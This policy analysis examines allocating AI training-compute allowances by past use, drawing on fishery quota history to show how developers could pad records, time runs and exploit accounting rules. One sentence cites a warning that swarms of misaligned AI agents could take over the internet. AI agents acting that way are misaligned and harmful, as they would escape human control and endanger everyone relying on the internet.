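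OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help but prefer other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. A common limit is not divided into shares, so a developer could not gain a larger share by training more beforehand.

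None of these proposals would divide training compute by past use. The one that comes closest concerns the running of finished models.

### A cap-and-trade scheme for running models

Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a limited number of allowances to pollute, and companies can sell the ones they don't need. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI, to cut energy use and help smaller companies. The scheme would cover only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping all the compute used for development would be unrealistic and harm research. Companies would get their yearly allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect charging for allowances would drive them abroad.

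They consider grandfathering, which they write as:

allowance = γ × past use

where γ is a fraction that a regulator lowers over time. A company that used 100 units would get 90 if γ were 0.9. Bornstein and Bedi cite research finding that grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in energy-efficient technology than the alternatives do. They prefer a method called benchmarking:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

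For a steelmaker, output is tonnes of steel and the benchmark is a good producer's emissions per tonne. The assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies, for example by favouring those that use clean energy. In the AI version, output is the number of operations a company runs, and the benchmark is the power needed per operation.

This makes past use matter again, because each company's own operations determine its allowance. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European Union's two-year rolling average as a way to measure output. A rolling average of landings tempted British boat owners to record ghost fish.

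Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would run fewer operations under their scheme, because each one would cost more. In their model, an operation normally costs a, which covers electricity and other expenses. Trading raises the cost to a + b, where b is the price of the allowance that the operation uses up, since the company could have sold it.

The proof covers a single year and treats the company's allowance as fixed. If next year's allowance instead depends on this year's operations, and the company is exactly as efficient as the benchmark, each operation uses up one allowance now and earns another next year. At a discount rate of 8%, next year's allowance is worth 0.93b today, so the operation costs only a + 0.07b, and most of the reason to cut back is gone. If the company uses 10% less power per operation than the benchmark, each operation would earn allowances worth 1.03b, so the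 scheme would slightly subsidise operations that the company didn't need. Making the benchmark stricter every year would reduce this effect but not remove it.

### Three developers and one qualifying year

Suppose a government divides training compute by past use, and the industry consists of three developers. In the qualifying year, A uses 50 units, B uses 30 and C uses 20, so C should get 20% of the allowances.

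C then adds a 30-unit training run only to build its record. Its total rises to 50 units and the industry's to 130, so C's share rises from 20% to 38.5%. A's share falls from 50% to 38.5%, and B's from 30% to 23.1%.

The same run would have raised A's share by less, to 61.5% (80 units out of 130), a gain of 11.5 percentage points compared with C's 18.5. A's extra training mostly dilutes A's own record, just as extra landings do for a company that already catches half the fish. A newcomer with no record would gain 23.1 points from a 30-unit run. The reward for training only to build a record is therefore greatest for small and new developers, if they can pay for it.

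If all three developers add 60%, they use 80, 48 and 32 units. Total training rises from 100 units to 160, but their shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%, just as shares stayed the same in the invented fishery when all 50 boats fished harder. C still had a reason to expand, because if it had stayed at 20 units while the others grew, its share would have dropped to 13.5% (20 of 148 units).

The small number of developers might limit the waste. In the contest model used earlier for fishing, three identical contestants together spend two-thirds of the prize's value competing for it, and five spend 80%. That could still be a lot of money if a company needs an allowance to keep up with its rivals.

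### A fixed total or growth from past use

The rush does more damage if the limit depends on the records. The table compares two rules. Under one, the government fixes the industry's total at 100 units a year and divides it among developers according to past use. Under the other, each developer may use 10% more than it used in the qualifying year.

| What happens in the qualifying year | C's allowance, fixed total | All allowances, fixed total | C's allowance, 10% growth | All allowances, 10% growth |
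|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains for the record | 20 | 100 | 22 | 110 |
| C adds 30 units | 38.5 | 100 | 55 | 143 |
| Everyone adds 60% | 20 | 100 | 35.2 | 176 |

With a fixed total, the rush to build up a training record wastes money in the qualifying year but doesn't raise the later limit. A and B lose allowances when C inflates its record, so they have a good reason to question C's extra run. Under the growth rule, C's run doesn't reduce their allowances, so they have less reason to complain, and each can gain by doing the same.

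Requiring cuts instead of allowing growth doesn't solve this. Suppose the government tells each developer to cut its training to 80% of its record, which is grandfathering with γ at 0.8. If the developers have all inflated their records by 60%, they are still allowed to use 128 units in total, 28% more than they used before the rush.

The government could choose the percentage, γ, after seeing the records. If it wanted a total of 100 units and the records added up to 160, it would set γ at 0.625, which amounts to fixing the total. A developer that trained normally while the others rushed could then use only 62.5% of what it used before.

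A fixed total is also vulnerable if the government bases it on recent training, because a rush to train would raise the total for everyone. Fishery managers can base a TAC on a scientific estimate of the stock, but there is no agreed estimate of how much AI training is safe, so the government would be tempted to start from recent use.

### How training differs from fishing

A training run done to raise a company's record of compute use may also produce a useful model, which lowers the run's net cost. Suppose C's extra run costs $300 million and would earn it a larger allowance, worth $500 million, if the year counts toward the allocation. If the run produces nothing else of value, it pays only if the chance that the year will count is above 60%. If it also produces a model worth $240 million to C, the net cost is $60 million and the threshold falls to 12%.

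Speculative fishing also brings in some money, but a tonne of fish sells for about the same price whatever the owner's reason for catching it. Training runs vary much more in value, since one might produce a better product and another a near copy of a model the company already has. Developers would presumably pick the most useful run, so they would waste less than the fishing example suggests. The regulator would also find speculative runs much harder to identify, because the company could give an ordinary business reason for nearly all of them.

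The time needed to obtain chips and power limits a late rush. An owner with an idle boat and a permit can be fishing within days, but a developer that wants more computing power usually has to order chips, find or build a data centre and arrange electricity, which can take many months or longer. If a government announced that the qualifying year would end in three months, few developers could add much capacity in time.

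But developers could move chips they already have. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to improve models and 19% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle. Suppose that 20 of the 64 points are training runs that count towards the allowance and the rest are mostly small experiments. Moving 12 points from experiments to training runs would raise the company's record by 60% without any new chips. Chips that can be moved like this are the closest equivalent in AI to a boat with a latent permit. And if the government takes as long to decide on allowances as American fishery managers took over halibut quotas, developers would have plenty of time to build data centres as well.

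Moving chips away from experiments could even slow AI progress for a while. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a developer moved a fifth of its research compute to runs that taught it nothing, its software progress would slow by about 10%. If it instead bought 60% more compute and used all of it for real research, without adding labour, progress would speed up by about 24%. These figures are rough because the exponents are assumptions, but a rush could push progress in either direction, depending on where the compute comes from and what developers do with it.

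The most serious difference from fishing is that the extra training may speed up progress and so create the risk that the cap is meant to limit. A fish stock can recover once boats catch less, as the jack mackerel stock did, but a cap on later training doesn't remove a dangerous model trained during the qualifying year or the methods its developer learned. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he was even roughly right about the speed, a year of training to build a record could use up much of the time the cap was supposed to gain.

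Developers doing extra training runs to build a record would also tend to choose the more dangerous kind. Retraining an old model just to use up operations adds hardly any risk, but it gives the company nothing to sell. Training a more capable model is riskier, but its net cost is often lower because the company can use the model or sell access to it.

Large developers might restrain themselves a little, like the large countries in the fishing model of Bergland and colleagues. If a government set a lower total when it saw AI advancing quickly, A would bear half of the reduction. This restraint depends on the government responding to a rush by lowering the limit. A government that based the limit on recent use would raise it instead.

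### Why past compute can reward inefficiency

Basing compute allowances on past training compute is rather like allocating fishing quota by the fuel each boat burned. Training compute measures what a developer used, while landings measure what a boat produced. A skilled crew that catches more fish in a day therefore gets more quota, but a skilled AI developer that trains an equally good model with fewer operations gets a smaller allowance.

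Suppose two developers train equally capable models in the qualifying year, one with 90 units of compute and the other, whose methods are three times as efficient, with 30. If a fixed total of 100 units a year is then divided in proportion to past use, they get 75 and 25. The efficient developer's 25 units do as much as 75 would with the other's methods, so the allocation cancels its advantage. If the inefficient developer then copies the better methods, it can do three times as much training as the company that invented them.

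Efficiency varies enough for this to matter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do. A researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

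The 10^26 figure has limits as evidence. The statement covers only "most" models, so it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. It also describes the training of released models, and a company may spend far more compute on experiments and on models it never releases.

A more basic objection is that developers who find better methods usually keep their chips busy and train a better model, rather than train the same model with less compute. A's larger record may then mean that A had more money and chips, not that it used them carelessly. In that case grandfathering would reward wealth more than inefficiency. It would still give developers less reason to economise during the qualifying year, because any operations they saved and did not use elsewhere would reduce their later allowance.

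Bornstein and Bedi's form of benchmarking doesn't fix the problem, because it compares the power companies use per operation. This rewards better chips and cooling, but a company that learns to answer the same questions with a third of the operations has a third of the output by their measure, and eventually gets a third of the allowance.

The government could instead base allowances on how capable each developer's models are, which would be closer to landings, but no unit of capability is as simple as a tonne of fish. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same pretraining loss, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer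 rewards a model for good answers. An allocation based on pretraining loss would have treated the Sonnet models almost equally and favoured GPT-4.5 over o3. Rewarding capability would also encourage developers to build the strongest models they could before the cap began, which is probably worse for safety than rewarding wasted operations.

The definition of training would also affect what developers did. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for use under a limit on compute. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the limit, so they would rather count too much as capability work than too little. In a qualifying year, a developer would instead want to describe everything it did as training, and a broad definition would let it claim a bigger record. A government that used one definition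 for both purposes would make one of these problems worse.

### What AI companies have done before expected rules

Chip purchases before American export controls are the clearest case of AI companies hurrying to act ahead of a rule. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. The United States tightened the controls that October, but about $4 billion of the chips were not due until 2024. Long delivery times can thus prevent companies from getting chips before a rule changes, even if they order early.

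This only partly resembles building a record, because the companies wanted the chips themselves and nobody had offered them a larger ration later for buying more earlier. It is closer to fishing in an area before it closes, as boats may have done around the Phoenix Islands. Demand for chips was also growing everywhere after ChatGPT's release, so the companies would have placed some of the orders anyway. Still, the orders make a rush for compute allowances more believable, because they suggest that large AI companies will commit billions of dollars when they expect a rule to make computing power scarce.

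Bornstein and Bedi argue that, once the controls were in place, the shortage pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. A binding limit on compute can therefore encourage better methods. But a grandfathered limit would discourage efficiency in the years before it took effect, because a developer's use in those years would determine how much compute it got later.

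Anthropic has delayed training that would add to its record. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), it postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January 2027 to improve security and alignment. It also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents these steps as a voluntary start on the legislation he proposes.

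A delay like this could greatly reduce a developer's share if a government later counted training by calendar year, because developers do much of their training in a few very large runs. Suppose 20 of A's 50 units came from one run, and A postponed it from November to January. A's record for the year would be 30 units out of 80, so its share would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of how it would behave with an allowance at stake. The law Amodei wants would limit models by their capabilities, and Anthropic had no particular reason to think that training in 2026 would earn it anything later. For the same reason, other companies' large training runs are not evidence of a rush. Competition for customers explains them well enough, just as a ready market could explain the growth in wreckfish landings.

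Companies have also begun to publish figures that a government could later use to set allowances. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and notes that the numbers would probably shift if companies coordinated on pacing. Anthropic says its purpose is to inform the public. But if a government based allowances on such a snapshot, a developer that had already slowed down would receive less than one that had not, and other companies would have a reason to postpone slowing down until after the snapshot was taken.

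## Setting a cut-off date for training compute

A government that wanted to divide compute allowances by past training would have to choose a cut-off date, as a fishery council does. But training compute grows far faster than fish landings, so any date would be a worse choice than it would be for a fishery.

### Who could announce a date

American fishery managers announce control dates under a law that already lets the government limit access. No American agency seems to have a similar power to ration training compute. An agency could still publish a warning, but developers would have little reason to believe it until Congress gave it that power.

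Congress could write the date into the law. The obvious choice is the day a sponsor introduces the bill, or earlier, because any later date gives developers time to respond. But some people see a bill before it is public. In autumn 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal AI bill with a few congressional offices, and a version later reached the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who wrote that Anthropic was still working out whether its ideas on pacing could become policy language. If a later Anthropic draft named a cut-off date, the company would know the date before its rivals did.

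Developers could not agree on a date and divide the allowances among themselves without legal risk. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most such agreements, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a formal agreement to pause AI development could fall into this category. An agreement on allowances looks even riskier because it would fix how much each rival could produce, much as a cartel does.

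A safety defense might not help. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

AI companies have already been sued over much less than a division of compute allowances. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, alleging an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *Lawsuit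 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

The suit may well fail, since publicly supporting an essay is very different from signing a contract. But a date set by statute would avoid most of the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Developers could still lobby over the date, as boat owners do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The same concern applies to a cut-off date, since moving it by a few months could shift a large share of the allowances.

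No international body can set a date that binds both the United States and China. The countries fishing for jack mackerel had to create an organisation before they could divide the catch. While they negotiated, they adopted a fleet limit that left them months to send more ships. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline gives neither country any say over how much compute the other uses for training.

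China would also have its own reason to reject past training as the basis. American export controls have kept advanced chips from Chinese developers, so they have probably used less compute for training than they otherwise would have. An allocation based on their past use would prolong the effect of the controls. A cut-off date before the first controls were imposed in October 2022 would avoid this, but it would be more than four years old, which is a long time in AI.

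### How growth changes the choice of years

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. An industry that uses 1 unit in the first year uses 4 in the second and 16 in the third, so the third year accounts for 16 of the 21 units, or 76%. In a fishery with steady landings, the last of three years would account for a third of the catch.

| Growth per year | Last year's share of a three-year total | Size of runs three years ago, compared with today | Size of runs seven years ago |
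|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | The same | The same |
| Threefold | 69% | 1/27 | 1/2,187 |
| Fourfold | 76% | 1/64 | 1/16,384 |
| Fivefold | 81% | 1/125 | 1/78,125 |

The current estimate is close to the bottom row. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That estimate is for individual models rather than each company's yearly total, and most developers keep the real figures secret. Spending is easier to observe. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, though spending also covers the compute that serves customers. Fourfold a year is a reasonable figure for illustration.

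At that rate, a longer qualifying period does little to discourage a rush. In a steady fishery, counting three years instead of one cuts the value of an extra tonne by two-thirds. In the AI example, adding the two earlier years raises the total from 16 units to 21, so an extra unit in the last year loses only 24% of its value.

A government could weight the years equally by averaging each developer's three annual percentages of the industry's training. This would restore the two-thirds reduction, but it would give a lot of credit for very small runs. A developer that did half the training in the first year and then stopped would get 16.7% of the allowances, compared with 2.4% if the government added up the units. A newcomer that did 30% of the training in the last year would get 10% instead of 23%.

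As a cut-off date ages, it also starts to hurt newcomers much sooner than it would in fishing. Suppose two developers use the same amount of training compute today, but one has been increasing its use fourfold a year and the other threefold. If the government based allowances on their use three years ago, the faster-growing developer would get 30% of their combined allowance. If it used figures from seven years ago, that developer would get 12%. The control date for Pacific whiting quota was about seven years old, and many of the owners from that time were still fishing, whereas a date seven years before December 2026 would be earlier than Anthropic's founding.

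A recent date has the opposite problem. If training grows smoothly at fourfold a year, the last three months hold about 39% of a year's training, so even a short warning would give developers time to add training in the months that matter most. They could not build much new capacity in that time, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, but they could rent it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other customers are using much of the rest, so renting it quickly would be expensive, but an allowance could be worth the price.

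The least bad choice is probably the latest full year before anyone had reason to expect allowances, announced without warning. If the choice were made in December 2026, that might be the year to the end of August, just before Amodei's essay. People had already called for slower AI development by then, but developers had little reason to think that extra training would get them a larger allowance.

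Such a date would not stay useful for long. If the government issued allowances two years later, training runs would be 16 times as large as those in the record. Alaska's halibut programme opened more than four years after the last landings that counted, and after a delay that long, training runs would be more than 256 times as large. Developers would expect the government to abandon a date that old, for the same reasons that fishermen doubt old control dates. So a cut-off for compute could work only if the government issued allowances within months of announcing it.

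Some training runs would also be under way on any date the government chose. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and projects that they will approach nine months by around 2027. The government should therefore credit operations on the day they take place. If it credited a whole run on the day it finished, a run that ended a week after the cut-off date would earn no credit, and developers would have a reason to cut runs short.

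### Limits while the government decides

A cut-off date takes away credit for later training but does not stop it. Developers would keep expanding because most of their training pays for itself. A government that wanted allowances for safety reasons would therefore need some limit on training until the allowances took effect, just as fishery managers need an interim limit on catches when a stock is in trouble.

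Freezing each developer's training compute at its current level would be quick, but it is a form of grandfathering, so any advance warning would start a rush. The percentage cap that Larsen and Dean propose would avoid this. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they would use to set up something more durable. A government with such a cap in working order could also take its time over allowances, or decide it doesn't need them.

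### What counts as training

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material written by AI models). A record of pretraining alone would be simple, but it would undercount the compute of developers that relied on the newer methods.

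The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a much fuller definition. Developers gain by reporting less compute under this definition because the Commission uses it to decide which models need extra safety checks, but they would gain by reporting more if it were used to set allowances.

| Type of compute | Does it count in the EU? | Likely effect if it decided allowances |
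|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the model | Yes | Developers train models for longer than is useful |
| Synthetic data kept private, including discarded samples | Yes | Developers generate data and throw it away |
| Synthetic data released to the public | No | Developers keep their data private |
| Failed experiments | No | Developers describe failures as early stages of successful runs |
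| Safety testing | No | Developers have less reason to spend compute on tests |

The rule on discarded data would be especially easy to exploit. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. A developer could instead generate 1,000 samples, keep 10, and record ten times as much compute. Catch history doesn't have this problem because it covers only the fish that a boat brings ashore.

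The Commission's totals also overlap. If a developer builds on an existing model, the compute used for that model counts towards the new one. Suppose a developer uses 20 units on a base model and 1 unit on each of three specialised versions. Each version has a total of 21 units, so the three totals add up to 63, although the developer used only 23. A record for allowances would have to count each operation only once.

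Credit for training on rented chips should probably go to the developer that ran the training rather than the cloud company that owned the chips, because the developer decides how much to train. The Alaskan halibut programme similarly credited people who leased a boat rather than the boat's owner.

### What developers already have to document

EU rules come closest to requiring a usable record. A developer has to estimate a model's training compute to know which rules apply. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify it. The Commission expects developers to write down their method, their assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

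The United States has less. A federal executive order that measured training compute is now defunct. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. But to comply, a developer needs to know only whether a model has passed the threshold.

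That threshold misses some important models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect the company more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently.

An allocation would need each company's total training compute by date, which neither the EU nor California requires. A government would have to reconstruct those totals from private records that developers kept for other reasons.

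The EU's accuracy standard is also too loose for dividing allowances. The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30% of it. In the earlier example, developer C used 20 of the industry's 100 units. It could report 28.5, still within the margin, and raise its share from 20% to 26% without any extra training. An error of that size hardly matters for a model far above or below a threshold, but any error changes developers' shares when allowances are divided.

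### Checking a claimed record

The Commission gives two ways to estimate training compute, and an auditor could use each to check the other. One multiplies four figures:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. The other method works for many large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

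Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on.

Suppose a developer claims 5 × 10^26 operations for a run on 100,000 chips over 90 days. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^26, so the claim implies utilisation of 64%. If the developer's other runs reached about 40%, the auditor should suspect that the true figure is nearer 3.1 × 10^26. The number of parameters and training tokens would help the auditor check the claim.

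Outside records can confirm some of these figures. Purchase records and cloud bills show how many chips the developer had and for how long. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the run should have consumed about 300 million kilowatt-hours, which would be hard to hide from the electricity company. But a power bill doesn't show whether the electricity was used for training or for serving customers.

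Auditors would have some advantages over fisheries inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) publishes outside estimates for five top developers. These estimates could expose a greatly inflated claim, but they would be too rough to settle a dispute over a few percentage points.

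Better records would have to start before the qualifying year. Larsen and Dean want developers to log every job with its user, chip type, time, code and data, and to publish audited summaries, perhaps every two weeks. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute was used without revealing private details. Neither system can recover figures that nobody recorded, so starting one now would help only with later years, when developers might already be training models to build up their record of compute use.

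Penalties would also have to rise, because SB 53 caps fines at $1 million and an allowance could be worth hundreds of millions. Larsen and Dean suggest putting compute disclosures in a company's SB 53 safety framework at first, then moving them to documents that carry more serious liability, such as its financial reports.

### Padded runs and affiliates

The easiest way to pad a compute record is to perform real operations that have little use. A developer could keep training a finished model for another month, and the chip, cloud and power records would all match. Only an early cut-off date would prevent this, as with an idle boat sent out to build catch history.

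A developer could also raise its recorded compute by training at lower numerical precision. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and chips can usually perform more low-precision operations in the same hour. An auditor could compare the precision of each run with that of runs from before anyone expected allowances, though developers also have good technical reasons to change precision.

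Affiliated companies might both claim the same compute. Suppose C rents chips to a start-up that it partly owns, and the start-up uses 10 units to train a model. C might claim the 10 units because it owned the chips, while the start-up claims them because it ran the training. The dispute would resemble the one between Russia and Peru over the same jack mackerel. An auditor could catch the double claim by matching chips and dates if both companies had to submit their logs.

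Crediting all 10 units to C would be harder to challenge if C controls the start-up. But C could sell the start-up after the qualifying year and keep the allowance, and the start-up might then train outside the scheme or apply for help as a newcomer. The government would have to decide whether a training record stays with the seller or moves with the business. It should also treat companies under common control as one when counting past training and enforcing the limit.

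A company could also inflate its record by building on someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 30 units to train and adds 11 of its own, which is enough to make it a provider. Under the Commission's cumulative method, the new model's training compute is 41 units, but the company should get credit for only the 11 it added.

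Once allowances applied, developers would have the opposite reason to use affiliates, because they could split a large run among several companies to stay under a limit. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect such splitting. That would not help with data centres that the authorities don't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft plan for verifying agreements between rival countries, leaves that problem out of scope. A country would willingly show inspectors its data centres while past training earned credit, but might hide new ones afterwards.

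### Alternatives that ignore past training

An auction would remove the reason to build a record. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and others, would auction permits to build computing capacity and let companies trade them. The state would pay the revenue to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that this spreads the income but leaves ownership of the computers with a small group. The richest developers could also outbid everyone else. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to You.

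Trading and saving permits could cause problems however the permits are allocated. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies keep unused allowances for later. That may be sensible for running finished models, but a developer could use several years of saved training allowances on one very large run. If such runs are the main danger, the government would need to limit each run as well as the yearly total.

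Equal shares would help small developers most. With 100 units and three developers, each would get 33.3, so A would have to cut its training by a third or buy allowances from the others. The objection, as in fishing, is that companies would compete to be counted. If training one model with 10^25 operations were enough to qualify, the number of claimants could grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that level by the end of 2028. Many would come from the same companies, but a fixed threshold gets cheaper to reach every year.

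The government could instead let developers train more only when they meet safety conditions. Under Pachocki's roughly similar proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would stop at an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a milestone.

It is hard to decide when a developer has met the conditions, because nobody has a good measure of whether a company understands its models. Developers would train their models to pass the tests, and established companies could press for conditions that newcomers can't afford to meet. The conditions also would not limit total compute, so if every developer met them, all could expand at once. Developers might also rush to train their most capable models before the conditions took effect.
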